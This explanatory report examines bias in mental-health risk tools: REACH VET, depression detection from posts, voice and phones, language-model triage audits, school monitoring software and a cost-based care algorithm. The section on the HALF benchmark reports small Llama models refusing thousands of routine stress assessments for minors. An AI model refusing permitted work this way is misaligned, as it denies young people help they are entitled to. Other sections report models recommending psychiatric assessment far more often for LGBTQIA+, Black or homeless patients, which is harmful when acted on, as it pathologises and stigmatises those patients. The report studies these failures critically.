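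Flagged patients completed more appointments, had fewer psychiatric admissions and were more likely to get a new safety plan, a written list of steps to take in a crisis. The share with a recorded suicide attempt fell by an extra two percentage points, or five after adjustment for age and sex. Clinicians may also have detected more attempts because they watched flagged patients more closely, in which case the true reduction was larger.

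The researchers found no effect on suicide deaths within six months. In *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk*, Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025) examined suicide deaths again with more patients and up to two years of follow-up. The hazard ratio for suicide, where 1 means no effect, was 1.25 at 12 months (95% confidence interval 0.94 to 1.67) and 0.92 at 24 months (0.68 to 1.24). These intervals are compatible with a worthwhile benefit or with none. Detecting a 10% difference over a year would take about 1.4 million patients, and the study had 266,246 observations.

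Many flagged patients were already getting care. Staff at all seven facilities told GAO they knew most of these patients. Between February 2017 and June 2021, 72% of the model's flags were for someone it had flagged more than once.

These results suggest another way the model may have disadvantaged women. VHA trained it to predict death by suicide, but the outreach has a measured effect only on attempts. Dent and colleagues point out that men make up a larger share of people who die by suicide than of people who survive an attempt, and suggest that the programme may work less well for men. If so, ranking veterans by their risk of an attempt would probably put more women on the list and prevent more harm. VHA could reply that deaths matter most and that the studies were too small to rule out an effect on them. Neither study reports results for women separately, so this remains a hypothesis,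 but VHA could test it using its records.

### REACH VET 2.0

In June 2025, VHA replaced the model with REACH VET 2.0. The new version includes military sexual trauma and partner violence and no longer uses race or ethnicity, according to *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025). Developers have also removed race from some kidney and heart scores.

The two factors are a small part of the change. *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients*, published in BMJ Mental Health in 2026, presents a model with 650 inputs, including measures of the area where a patient lives. Its developers used data on more than 7 million veterans from 2016 to 2019 and combined several algorithms. Because so much changed at once, a better result for women would not show that the reporters had identified the right omissions.

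According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's summary of the paper, the new model finds more cases and performs equitably across demographic groups. The summary gives no figures for women or any other group, and "equitably" could refer to AUC, calibration or sensitivity. To show whether women are now better served, VHA would need to report how many of the women who attempted or died by suicide were flagged by each version, with both versions flagging the same total number of patients.

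## Does depression detection from language, voice and phone data work for everyone?

Suicide-risk models rely on medical records, so they have little data on people who rarely see a doctor. Researchers have therefore tried to detect depression from data that people produce anyway, such as social media posts, speech, and the calls and movements that a phone records. In a comparison of matched Facebook users, a model based on posts worked moderately well for White users and barely at all for Black users. Most studies of speech and interviews have been too small to show which groups the models work less well for, and some of the models hardly worked for anyone.

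### Learning from a questionnaire

To build such a tool, researchers ask volunteers to fill in a depression questionnaire and share their posts, a voice recording or their phone data. The questionnaire is usually the PHQ-9, whose answers are also inputs to the MHRN suicide-risk models. It scores nine symptoms from 0 to 3 each, and a total of 10 or more is commonly counted as depression. The PHQ-8 is the PHQ-9 without the question about suicidal thoughts.

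Software turns each volunteer's data into numbers, such as how often they write "I", how high their voice is or how many calls they make. A model learns which numbers go with high questionnaire scores, and the researchers test it on other volunteers. Because the questionnaire score is the label, the model learns to predict what people report about themselves rather than what a psychiatrist would find.

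The field relies heavily on a few questionnaires and datasets. Of the ten studies compared in *Use and Performance of Language-based Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models*, nine used the PHQ-8 or PHQ-9 depression questionnaires, and five used the same collection of US interviews or its extended version. Only four tested their models on data from outside the training set.

### Facebook posts by Black and White users

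Rai, Stade and colleagues (2024), in *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*, studied US adults who had filled in the PHQ-9 and shared their Facebook status updates. Only 438 of the 2,121 people with enough text were Black, so the researchers matched Black and White users by age and gender, which left 434 in each group. The groups had written similar amounts, with medians of about 12,600 words for Black users and 14,300 for White users.

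The researchers trained one set of models only on White users and another only on Black users, then tested each on both groups. The table shows the correlation between predicted and actual PHQ-9 scores, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Some models used counts of words, phrases and topics, while others used BERT, an early language model that converts text into numbers.

| Input | Trained on | Tested on White users | Tested on Black users |
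|---|---|---|---|
| Words, phrases and topics | White users | 0.392 | 0.132 |
| Words, phrases and topics | Black users | 0.204 | 0.126 |
| BERT | White users | 0.347 | 0.104 |
| BERT | Black users | 0.161 | 0.058 |

A correlation of 0.392 means the predictions account for about 15% of the variation in White users' scores, which is too little to diagnose anyone. For Black users, they account for less than 2% at best. Science News' *Language models may miss signs of depression in Black people’s Facebook posts* reports that public health officials have been testing similar programs to spot spikes in depression across a population. With correlations this low, such a program could easily miss a spike in a mostly Black community.

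Having too few people from a group in the training data, a common explanation for gaps like this, does not fully explain this one. The researchers told Penn LDI, their university's health economics institute, that developers had trained earlier models on Twitter and Reddit, where White men are over-represented. But in this study, a model trained on Black users did no better on Black users than the White-trained model did (0.126 against 0.132), even though it had as many people to learn from and nearly as much text.

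A possible reason is that some language patterns were linked to depression only among White users. White users with more severe depression used "I", "me" and "my" more often. Black users used these words more than White users overall, but no more when they were depressed. Five of 23 topics that expressed negative emotion, including worthlessness, self-criticism and being an outsider, also became more common with depression only among White users.

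More posts from Black users would let a model measure these missing relationships more precisely, but would not create them. The extra posts might still help the model find other markers of depression, because 434 people is a small sample for a model with thousands of inputs. The researchers also found no significant racial difference in how the other 18 topics related to depression, so the results do not rule out signs of depression in Black users' posts.

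The word "I" is also not a reliable marker of depression everywhere. *Detecting depression of Chinese microblog users via text analysis* found that first-person singular pronouns contributed little to its model. One likely reason is that depressed users of Weibo, a Chinese microblogging site, often left out the subjects of their sentences.

Rai and colleagues matched users only on age and gender, so income, education or region could explain part of the racial difference, although they say their matched design rules out other explanations. They also report the spread of PHQ-9 scores only for both groups combined. If Black users' scores varied less, the correlation would be lower for them even if the model worked equally well.

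### Two replies to the Facebook study

Rai and colleagues offered two explanations. Depression may not show in Black people's language, or it may show in ways they did not examine, such as other kinds of words, tone of voice or speed of speech.

In *Do “Black individuals” really display no linguistic markers of depression?* (2024), Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School puts more weight on the social media setting. De Freitas argues that many people hide their feelings there because they fear being judged, and that racism gives Black users further reason to keep mental illness private. A user could report severe symptoms on a confidential questionnaire but reveal nothing on Facebook. This would also explain why training on Black users' posts did not help.

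The argument is plausible, but the letter does not test it. Doing so would require public posts and private messages from the same people. De Freitas also notes that Black Americans differ widely in education, income and cultural identity, so a single result for the whole group could hide the fact that the models work for some of them.

Wang (2024), in *Large language models for depression prediction*, notes that Rai and colleagues' models trained on Black users predicted White users' scores better than Black users' scores, although models normally do best on people like those they were trained on. Neither of the explanations Rai and colleagues offered accounts for this. Wang says it casts doubt on their results, particularly since their article does not give the size of the test sets.

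The oddity may be due to chance. The published p-values match tests on all 434 people in each group, and with samples of that size, a difference as large as the one between 0.204 and 0.126 would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. The corresponding difference for BERT is not statistically significant either. If the oddity is real, it may be because a few markers are common to both groups but more closely tied to depression in White users' posts. The main gap, between 0.392 and 0.132, is much too large to be due to chance.

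Wang also objects that the researchers used BERT in a weak way, feeding its output into a regression instead of fine-tuning it (training it further on the task itself). A stronger model might well find signs of depression that this one missed, so it is too early to conclude that Black people's language contains none. But the same method reached 0.347 for White users, so its weakness cannot by itself explain the racial gap.

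### Interviews and large language models

In *Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection*, Junias, Kini and Chaspari (2025) tested a newer model in a more private setting, using transcripts of clinical interviews from DAIC-WOZ, a US dataset used by many studies. The dataset has 189 participants, and the racial comparison included only 33 with depression.

The older model was Mental-RoBERTa, a neural network already trained on text about mental health, which Junias and colleagues fine-tuned on the interviews. They compared it with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, which they gave one, three or five labelled interviews as examples before it judged a new one.

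They also retrained Mental-RoBERTa in two ways meant to make it fairer. Worst-group training concentrates on whichever group the model currently predicts worst. The other method adds a penalty proportional to the largest difference in error between any two groups. Balanced accuracy in the table is the average of sensitivity and the share of non-cases the model leaves unflagged, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

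| | African American | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants with depression | 9 | 3 | 21 |
| **Sensitivity** | | | |
| Mental-RoBERTa, ordinary training | 46% | 0% | 71% |
| Mental-RoBERTa, worst-group training | 74% | 88% | 63% |
| Mental-RoBERTa, fairness penalty | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| **Balanced accuracy** | | | |
| Mental-RoBERTa, ordinary training | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Mental-RoBERTa, worst-group training | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
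| Mental-RoBERTa, fairness penalty | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o-mini, one example | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.66 |

The model with the fairness penalty had nearly equal sensitivity across groups because it flagged almost everyone. Its balanced accuracy implies that it flagged roughly 85% of the people without depression in each group. This nearly useless model scores close to perfect on the fairness measure that Junias and colleagues used, because that measure compares only sensitivity.

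Worst-group training was more useful. It raised sensitivity for African American participants by 28 percentage points, but balanced accuracy hardly changed because more false alarms offset nearly all of the gain. Both measures fell for White participants. The improvement for Hispanic participants appears large, but it is based on only three people with depression.

GPT-4o-mini was most accurate for African American participants, the reverse of the pattern on Facebook. De Freitas would expect this from a private conversation and a newer model. But there were only nine depressed African American participants, so the result is only suggestive.

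The researchers then gave GPT-4o-mini a list of signs of depression to look for, and in another prompt also told it to treat people equally regardless of gender, race and other traits. Neither prompt consistently reduced the racial gaps. The list included first-person pronouns, whose use did not track depression among Black Facebook users. But when the prompt included one example, adding the list did not change accuracy for African American participants.

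The request for equal treatment may have slightly narrowed the gender gap. With one example and no guidance, GPT-4o-mini's sensitivity was 81% for women and 74% for men. With the full instructions, it was 81% and 78%. The article describes the original gap as statistically significant, but the p-value in its table is 0.07, above the usual cutoff of 0.05. With three or five examples, the gap was at most two points even without guidance.

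### Voices

People with depression often speak more quietly, slowly and monotonously. But pitch and other vocal qualities also differ between men and women, and to some extent between racial groups, so a model can mistake these group differences for signs of depression or its absence.

Yang, El-Attar and Chaspari (2024), in *Deconstructing demographic bias in speech-based machine learning models for digital health*, first used a model to estimate anxiety from pitch, loudness and two measures of unsteadiness in the voice, in recordings of 30 people speaking in public. Average self-reported anxiety ranged from 42 among African American women to 57 among Hispanic men, but the model's average estimates for all six groups of men and women fell between 50 and 52. The model therefore overestimated anxiety among African American speakers and underestimated it among Hispanic speakers.

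This could happen without any racial difference in how anxiety affects the voice. A model that learns little from its inputs tends to predict values close to the overall average, so its errors are largest for groups far from that average. The sample included only six African American speakers and two Hispanic women. The significance tests treated the 229 recordings as independent, although they came from 30 people, so the differences between groups are less certain than the p-values suggest.

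For depression, Yang and colleagues used interviews with 44 women and 63 men from DAIC-WOZ. A model using all 88 voice measures had a balanced accuracy of 53% for women and 50% for men. It flagged one woman and one man, so it missed at least 16 of the 17 women with depression and 13 of the 14 men. Strain (2024) wrote in a university press article, *AI for mental health screening may carry biases based on gender, race*, that the tools seemed to underdiagnose women more than men. But the study's results were mixed, and several versions of the model were more accurate for women.

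Removing the information about sex is hard because some of it also helps predict depression. The five measures most closely related to depression, four of which described pitch, were all among the 20 that best distinguished women from men. The researchers therefore trained a network to transform the measures so that they still predicted depression but no longer revealed the speaker's sex. The best version reached a balanced accuracy of 65% for women and 63% for men, with nearly equal sensitivity. They chose it after testing thirteen versions on the same people, so it would probably do worse on other people.

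Voice measures of depression may not work across countries either. Cameron, Cheong and colleagues (2024), in *Multimodal Gender Fairness in Depression Prediction*, compared 78 participants in a Chinese dataset with 275 in a US one, the extended version of DAIC-WOZ. Pitch, loudness and other sound measures differed significantly between depressed and non-depressed people in the Chinese data but not in the US data. The researchers could not tell whether depression affects speech differently in the two countries or whether the teams behind the datasets had collected their recordings differently.

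Larger tests have begun, including an evaluation of a speech-based model in a US health care organisation, *Digital Phenotyping for Detecting Depression Severity in a Large Payor-Provider System* (Karlin, Henry and colleagues, 2025). The researchers describe earlier work as mostly small pilot or feasibility studies in tightly controlled settings. Three of the seven work for Ellipsis Health, a company in the field, so an independent audit by subgroup would be valuable.

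### Phone sensors

A phone can record where its owner goes, how much they move, when they sleep and how often they call people. According to *Fairness in Mobile Phone–Based Mental Health Assessment Algorithms*, earlier studies linked all of these to mental health, along with the share of calls a person answered and the number of new contacts they made.

Phone-based tools that predict depression accurately in small groups of similar people do worse in larger, more diverse groups. Adler, Stamatis and colleagues (2024) investigated why in *Measuring algorithmic bias to analyze the reliability of AI tools*. Their tool rated some subgroups with depression at lower risk than healthier subgroups. The behaviours that predicted depression also differed between demographic and socioeconomic groups.

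Suppose a model learns from office workers that staying at home all day is a sign of depression. It would then rate a healthy person who works from home as high risk, and a depressed delivery driver, who travels all day for work, as low risk. A separate threshold for drivers would not solve this, just as separate thresholds did not close the gap for people with previous TB. The model would need a different signal, as with the Facebook posts. Adler and colleagues therefore suggest considering tools tailored to particular populations.

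### Four populations

The larger samples come from studies of models that predict depression from questionnaires and health data rather than from language, voice or phones. *Fairness and bias correction in machine learning for depression prediction* (Dang, Cascarano and colleagues, 2022) used data on people's lives, health and circumstances from four existing studies. The table gives results for logistic regression.

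| Population | People | With depression | Balanced accuracy | How much higher sensitivity was for women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US young people, many at risk of maltreatment | 911 | 363 | 0.62 | 41 points |
| French university students | 4,184 | 528 | 0.62 | Not significant |
| US national health survey | 36,259 | 3,168 | 0.72 | 17 points |
| UK Biobank volunteers | 461,033 | 18,112 | 0.73 | 11 points |

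In three of the four populations, the models missed a larger share of depressed men than of depressed women. In the US survey, the share missed was also 25 percentage points higher among depressed people with high incomes than among those with low incomes. In each case, the models detected a larger share of depressed people in the group with more recorded depression, which tends to happen when the same threshold is applied to groups with different base rates. The fourth population, French students, fits this pattern because men and women had similar rates of depression.

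The evidence on race is weaker. ICREA's research summary, *Beyond stereotypes*, says standard models predicted depression more often in women, people with lower incomes and White people. In the paper, most racial differences in sensitivity were not statistically significant. The exception was the study of US young people, where sensitivity was lower for Black than for White participants.

Leaving the sensitive trait out of the model only partly closed the gaps, because other inputs were related to it. Reweighting the training data to remove the link between the trait and depression reduced the income gap from 25 points to 9 with little loss of accuracy. Dang and colleagues also tried lowering the threshold for groups in which the model had low sensitivity, which found more of their cases but produced more false alarms. For the US young people, every method that narrowed the gap between the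 sexes made the model noticeably less accurate.

### Does the questionnaire measure the same thing in every group?

All of these corrections assume that the labels are right. If depressed men are less willing than depressed women to admit to symptoms, some of those a model misses will also be labelled as not depressed, so the errors won't show up in the data. The same can happen with unrecorded suicides. Dang and colleagues acknowledge that their labels may contain errors, but their study does not cover biased labels.

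Researchers check whether a questionnaire is comparable across groups by testing for measurement invariance, meaning that people with the same underlying level of depression tend to give the same answers whatever group they belong to. In their supplement, Rai and colleagues cite two studies that support measurement invariance for the PHQ-9, one in racially diverse US college students and the other in US adults by sex, race and education.

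The gap on Facebook is also too large to be likely to come from errors in the questionnaire. Random errors in PHQ-9 scores weaken any correlation with them, but the PHQ-9 would have to be only about a ninth as reliable for Black users as for White users for such errors alone to reduce the White-trained model's correlation from 0.392 to 0.132. Nothing in the evidence on the PHQ-9 suggests a difference that large.

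But tests of invariance mostly compare how answers to different questions relate to one another. If people in one group understated all their symptoms to a similar degree, the pattern of their answers could look normal even though their total scores were too low. Detecting this would require a measure of depression other than the questionnaire itself.

Depression scores may also not be comparable between countries. Cameron and colleagues cite research in which Japanese university students reported fewer positive feelings than American students, which made them appear more depressed although they may not have been. Kato (2021), in *Measurement Invariance in the Center for Epidemiologic Studies-Depression (CES-D) Scale*, tested a different questionnaire on 1,606 English speakers. White Americans and Australians scored lower than Indians, Filipinos and Singaporeans, and the gap between White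 people and Indians was especially large. These results do not show that the PHQ-9 has the same problem, but they are a reason to check a tool before using it in a new country.

Even if a depression questionnaire is equally sensitive and specific in two groups, its positive results are less reliable in the group where depression is rarer. Dang and colleagues give the PHQ-9's sensitivity and specificity for major depression as 88% each at a cutoff of 10. In a group where 10% of people have major depression, about 45% of those who score 10 or more would have it. Where 20% have it, the figure would be about 65%. A tool that predicted PHQ-9 results perfectly would therefore be wrong about a larger share of the people it flagged in the first group.

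Using clinicians' diagnoses instead of self-reported questionnaires would not guarantee fairness. Jiang, Seyedi and colleagues used diagnoses in *Evaluating and mitigating unfairness in multimodal remote mental health assessments*, a study of 73 people interviewed by video, because they considered the PHQ-9 questionnaire subjective and prone to over-reporting. They tested models based on faces, voices, language and heart rate, and none of these sources was consistently the fairest across race, gender, age and education. Adjusting the thresholds made the models fairer but less accurate. The researchers also cite evidence that clinicians disproportionately diagnose African Americans with psychotic disorders, so a model trained on diagnoses could reproduce the clinicians' errors.

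## Do language models and school monitoring software judge distress by identity?

Doctors and patients can describe a case to a large language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, and ask what care the patient needs. Researchers have tested whether the advice changes with the patient's stated identity, and in several tests it did. Most strikingly, models recommended mental-health assessment for LGBTQIA+ patients (lesbian, gay, bisexual, transgender, queer, intersex or asexual) far more often than for other patients with the same complaint.

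Schools use monitoring software to scan pupils' writing for signs of self-harm. The software has revealed some LGBTQ pupils' identities to staff, but the evidence comes from surveys and released records rather than controlled tests.

### Changing only the patient's identity

Researchers run identity-swap tests with invented patients, changing only the stated race, sex, orientation or housing. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of emergency triage (deciding how urgently a patient needs care), changed the patient's gender and first name but kept the complaint, vital signs, medical history, medications and allergies. It left out cases such as pregnancy, where a swap would make no sense.

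They also changed gender and name separately. In one version, "Keisha, 59-year-old female" became male. In another, Keisha became Aaliyah, a name from the same racial and gender group. The name change is a useful check because a model can give different answers to the same question. If changing the name altered the advice as often as changing the gender, the apparent effect of gender would be noise.

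A high rate of changed answers does not by itself show that a model disadvantages a group. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites an audit in which swapping the patient's gender changed 9.9% to 43.8% of triage decisions, depending on the model. If half of a model's changes rated women's cases as more urgent and half rated them as less urgent, the model would be unreliable but would not favour either sex.

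Even a clear effect of identity does not show harm, because no clinician had the chance to overrule the model. Giving everyone identical advice is also not always right. HealthDay's *Mental Health Disparities Seen Among Sexual, Gender Minority Populations* reports that transgender men had about twice the odds of depression compared with cisgender heterosexual men, so a doctor might reasonably ask a transgender man more about his mood.

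### Mental-health assessments in the emergency department

In April 2025, Omar and colleagues published a test of nine language models in *Nature Medicine*. They gave each of 1,000 emergency cases 32 patient backgrounds and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* The models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental-health assessment for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended CT and MRI scans more often for patients with high incomes.

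*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the models advised mental-health assessment about six to seven times as often for LGBTQIA+ subgroups as for other groups. The study's own abstract instead compares the rate for certain LGBTQIA+ subgroups with how often assessment was clinically indicated. A higher rate of depression is unlikely to explain the whole gap in either comparison, and neither clinical reasoning nor guidelines supported the differences.

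The same team found no improvement in GPT-5. In *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) tested it on 500 emergency cases, each written in 32 versions with different identity labels and one version without a label. For several LGBTQIA+ labels, GPT-5 recommended mental-health screening in 100% of cases, regardless of why the patient had come to hospital. GPT-4o had recommended it in 41% to 73% of cases for similar groups.

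Effects were much smaller in a test of ten models on digestive complaints. *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology* reports that the odds of models recommending a mental-health assessment were 1.50 times as high for Black transgender women as for the control group, 1.63 times as high for homeless Black patients, and about 1.5 times as high for patients with low incomes or no job. If the models recommended assessment for 20% of control patients, an odds ratio of 1.5 would mean they recommended it for 27% of the other group.

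One audit came closer to measuring harm by basing its triage cases on patient outcomes. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* summarizes the audit's finding that models changed patients' priority in harmful ways when the case mentioned psychiatric history, frequent visits, homelessness, age or substance use, but not when it mentioned race, language or insurance.

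### Psychiatric diagnosis and treatment by race

In *Racial bias in AI-mediated psychiatric diagnosis and treatment*, Bouguettaya and colleagues (2025) wrote ten psychiatric cases covering five diagnoses and used them to test Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and NewMes-15, a medical model based on Llama 3. Each case had one version that did not indicate the patient's race, one that implied the patient was African American and one that stated it.

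Two psychologists compared the answers and scored them for bias from 0 to 3. The models often proposed worse treatment when the case stated or implied race, but their diagnoses changed little. Most diagnosis scores were 1.5 or lower, according to *Schizophrenia Diagnoses By Large Language Models Show Highest Likelihood Of Racial Bias*. NewMes-15 showed the most bias and Gemini the least.

The study was small, testing four models on ten cases in three versions each. That makes 120 combinations, and the psychologists scored 120 answers, so each model apparently answered each version once. Random variation could account for some of the differences. The study also used patients of unstated race as the comparison, so it can't show how the models would have treated the same patients if they were White.

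A much larger test found big differences in diagnosis, but only when the symptoms were unclear. In *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, McCalla, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 1,152 invented cases to ten model configurations from five families. Half the cases described clear anorexia, and the models diagnosed it in virtually all of them, whoever the patient was. The rest were vaguer, describing symptoms such as reduced appetite after a stressful event, and the models diagnosed anorexia in only 23.6% of their answers.

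In a statistical model of the results, the odds of a depression diagnosis were 6.1 times as high for Black patients as for White patients, and 9.6 times as high for Latine patients. The odds of an anorexia diagnosis were 2.9 times as high for Asian patients as for White patients. They were less than half as high for women as for men, the reverse of the stereotype that anorexia is an illness of affluent White girls.

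The vague cases have no correct diagnosis, so these ratios do not measure errors. But if real patients with such symptoms had anorexia, the models would be more likely to recognize it in some groups than in others. The cases cover only one eating disorder and are written in three styles, so the ratios may not apply to other conditions.

*Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a systematic review, includes a study by Ito and colleagues that found no significant racial difference in GPT-4's diagnostic accuracy. *Somatic in the East, Psychological in the West?* (2025) cites an earlier test of ten language models on mental-health tasks. The models generally did well across gender and age, but their performance varied with religion and nationality.

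### Adding an identity to real messages

Identity swaps partly substitute for demographic information that most studies do not collect. *Large Language Models for Mental Health Prediction* (Bleuze, Fort and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 201 studies published from 2019 to 2024 in which language models predicted mental-health conditions from real text. Only 43 reported any demographic information, and 11 reported race, ethnicity or cultural background. Five discussed fairness between groups, but not all of those gave separate results for each group.

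The review, published in *JMIR AI*, found no rigorous validation in a realistic clinical setting. Two-thirds of the studies used social media or forum posts. BERT, the early language model used in the Facebook study of depression, appeared in 124 studies, and GPT-4 in only ten. The review's findings therefore describe the state of the research and don't show how current chatbots treat different groups.

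Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025) tested newer models by adding identities to real messages. Their benchmark, *HALF*, covers nine uses of language models, from hiring to medicine. They present its two mental-health tasks as detecting risk, although the titles of the underlying datasets describe something milder. CAMS concerns the causes of distress in social media posts, and SAD concerns everyday stressors in text messages.

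The researchers first ran each task without an identity cue, then added one for gender, ethnicity or age. They measured performance with an F1 score, which combines sensitivity and PPV and reaches 100 for a perfect model. The table shows some results for everyday stressors.

| Model | Score with no identity | Change, adult | Change, Western | Change, Arab | Change, minor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
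| Claude Sonnet 4 | 67.3 | −0.4 | −1.0 | −0.8 | −2.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 64.6 | 0.0 | −0.5 | −0.7 | −1.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.9 | −0.6 | −1.2 | −1.3 | −2.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.5 | −1.9 | −7.2 | −13.6 | −35.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.8 | −6.5 | −11.0 | −16.6 | −34.7 |

Identity made little difference to the larger models. The two Llama models did far worse when the message came from a minor, mainly because they refused to answer. Across the whole task, the smaller one refused more than 6,200 times and the larger more than 9,900. Mekky and colleagues attribute the refusals to inconsistent safety filters rather than prejudice, but the effect is still biased because a service built on either model would often give young people no assessment.

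HALF's fairness scores can mislead because they measure how much adding any identity changes a model's performance. On the causes-of-distress task, GPT-4.1 scored 0.10 for fairness, where 1 is best, and DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.74. Yet the gap between the identities with the best and worst results was 1.1 points for GPT-4.1 and 1.2 for DeepSeek-V3. GPT-4.1 got slightly worse whichever identity the researchers added, which is a weakness but doesn't disadvantage any one group much.

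### Models from 2026

Newer chatbots tend to overestimate the urgency of psychiatric cases even when the patient's identity isn't changed. Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, tested models including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 112 invented cases. The chatbots underestimated the urgency of 23 of 415 emergencies, but 97% of all their errors were overestimates. They chose the right level for only 20% of cases that needed assessment within a week.

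The study shows why a swap test needs a version with no identity label, although it did not compare identities. If a chatbot sends nearly everyone for assessment, LGBTQIA+ patients may have a very high referral rate without being treated differently.

Another 2026 study, *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*, suggests that models still make strong assumptions about identity and distress. It had models answer questionnaires on depression, anxiety and alcohol use as people with 120 combinations of race, gender identity, socioeconomic status and relationship status. Identity explained about 70% of the variation in average scores, and the choice of model explained 1.5%. Some variation would be realistic, since rates of mental illness differ between groups, and the models were given no individual symptoms.

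Identity effects can be very small in other medical tasks. In a test on dental X-rays, *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* found no effect of sex on GPT-5.4's recommendations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated women's prognosis better by about 4% of one step on a five-step scale. The same models may still judge distress unevenly, because that task leaves more room for assumptions about a patient's life than reading an X-ray does.

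### Software that scans pupils' writing

Gaggle scans documents, emails and chats in pupils' school accounts for signs of self-harm, violence and other problems. Its staff review what the software flags before alerting the school. GoGuardian sells a similar service, Beacon, which looks for signs of suicide risk in pupils' online activity.

Many alerts turn out to be harmless. The Associated Press (AP) reported in August 2025 that Gaggle had flagged more than 1,200 incidents to the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, over ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds to be non-issues, including more than 200 from homework. One pupil said the software had flagged a friend's college essay because it contained the words "mental health". The district later adjusted its settings to reduce false alarms.

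These figures imply a PPV of a little over one-third. This is not comparable to the 5.2% PPV of REACH VET, the suicide-risk model for US veterans, because a school alert can count as correct even if no one attempts suicide. The figures cover all pupils together, so they do not show whether false alarms were more common for some groups.

The evidence on LGBTQ pupils is more direct. Gaggle's word list used to include terms such as "gay" and "lesbian", so a pupil's poem about being gay was more likely to reach a reviewer than the same poem about being straight. Gaggle had defended the terms, saying that LGBTQ pupils face more bullying and a higher risk of suicide. In January 2023, The 74, an education news site, reported that the company had dropped them after accusations of discrimination.

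The software still exposes pupils who write about distress and identity together, even with the words dropped. In 2025 the Seattle Times and AP reported, based on records released by a school district in Vancouver, Washington, that alerts had potentially outed at least six pupils to school officials. In a 2022 survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US non-profit, 29% of LGBTQ pupils said that monitoring had outed them or someone they knew. The share who were themselves outed is probably much lower, since many pupils may have been thinking of the same person.

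GoGuardian's web monitoring has drawn similar criticism. In *Red Flag Machine* (2023), the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, found that the software had flagged counselling sites and pages about LGBTQ issues. These findings cover web pages flagged as unsuitable and do not measure how accurately Beacon detects suicide risk.

Some alerts seem to help. Lawrence officials told AP that Gaggle had detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. In *Artificial Intelligence–Based Student Activity Monitoring for Suicide Risk* (2023), RAND researchers interviewed school staff and others who said alerts had identified pupils not previously known to be at risk. But the researchers found little evidence of how often the software helped or harmed pupils. Estimating its effect on suicide attempts would require comparing similar schools with and without it.

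### The cost of being flagged too often

An unnecessary assessment takes time, may cost the patient money and can imply that being gay or transgender is itself a psychiatric problem. It may also discourage people from returning. *Evaluating anti-LGBTQIA+ medical bias in large language models* cites a finding that 18% of LGBTQIA+ people avoid health care because they fear mistreatment. Depression models that flag more healthy women than healthy men could harm women in similar ways.

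A referral may also leave a psychiatric entry in the patient's record, which can affect later care. Psychiatric history was one of the details that led models to change emergency priorities in harmful ways, so a patient flagged without good reason could later wait longer for emergency care if a model helps set priorities.

Pupils have less control over what happens after an alert. A school may call a parent who did not know that the pupil was gay, or send police to the home. AP reported that nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years in Polk County, Florida, led to 72 involuntary hospitalizations for psychiatric examination under state law. The count does not show how many of those pupils were in real danger and how many were confined because of a false alarm.

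## Why did a widely used care algorithm rank sick Black patients too low?

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a widely used care-management algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness. The algorithm scored Black patients too low because US health care spends less on them than on equally ill White patients. A high score brings extra medical help, so the algorithm harms sick patients when it scores them too low.

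### The programme and the patients

High-risk care management programmes give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses, help coordinating their care and extra primary care appointments. The programmes are expensive, so US health systems use algorithms to choose patients, assuming that the sickest will benefit most. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year. The study did not name the algorithm, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*. Government Technology's *NY Regulators Probe for Racial Bias in Health-Care Algorithm* identifies it as Impact Pro, which UnitedHealth Group's Optum division sells to hospitals.

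At the large academic hospital in the study, patients who scored above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the programme. For patients above the 55th percentile, the hospital asked their primary care doctors whether the programme would help. The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White insured patients from 2013 to 2015. Counting each patient once per year gave 11,929 records for Black patients and 88,080 for White patients.

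To judge the scores against a separate measure of illness, the researchers used hospital records to count each patient's active chronic conditions. They also looked at blood pressure and tests for blood sugar, cholesterol, kidney function and anaemia. The test results are a useful check because people who seldom see a doctor may have undiagnosed conditions, which the count would miss.

### Sicker at the same score

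At the 97th percentile of risk scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients' systolic blood pressure was also 5.7 mmHg higher than that of White patients with the same score, and their HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Obermeyer and colleagues used earlier research to calculate that these differences imply gaps in mortality of 7.6% and 30%, respectively.

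The researchers then simulated a programme without this gap by replacing healthier White patients above the 97th-percentile cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until patients at the margin were equally ill. Black patients' share of the automatic places rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. Both figures are percentages of places, though the study's abstract could be misread as saying that 46.5% of all Black patients would get help. If 3% of all yearly records qualify, the share of Black patients' records that qualify would rise from about 4.5% to about 12%.

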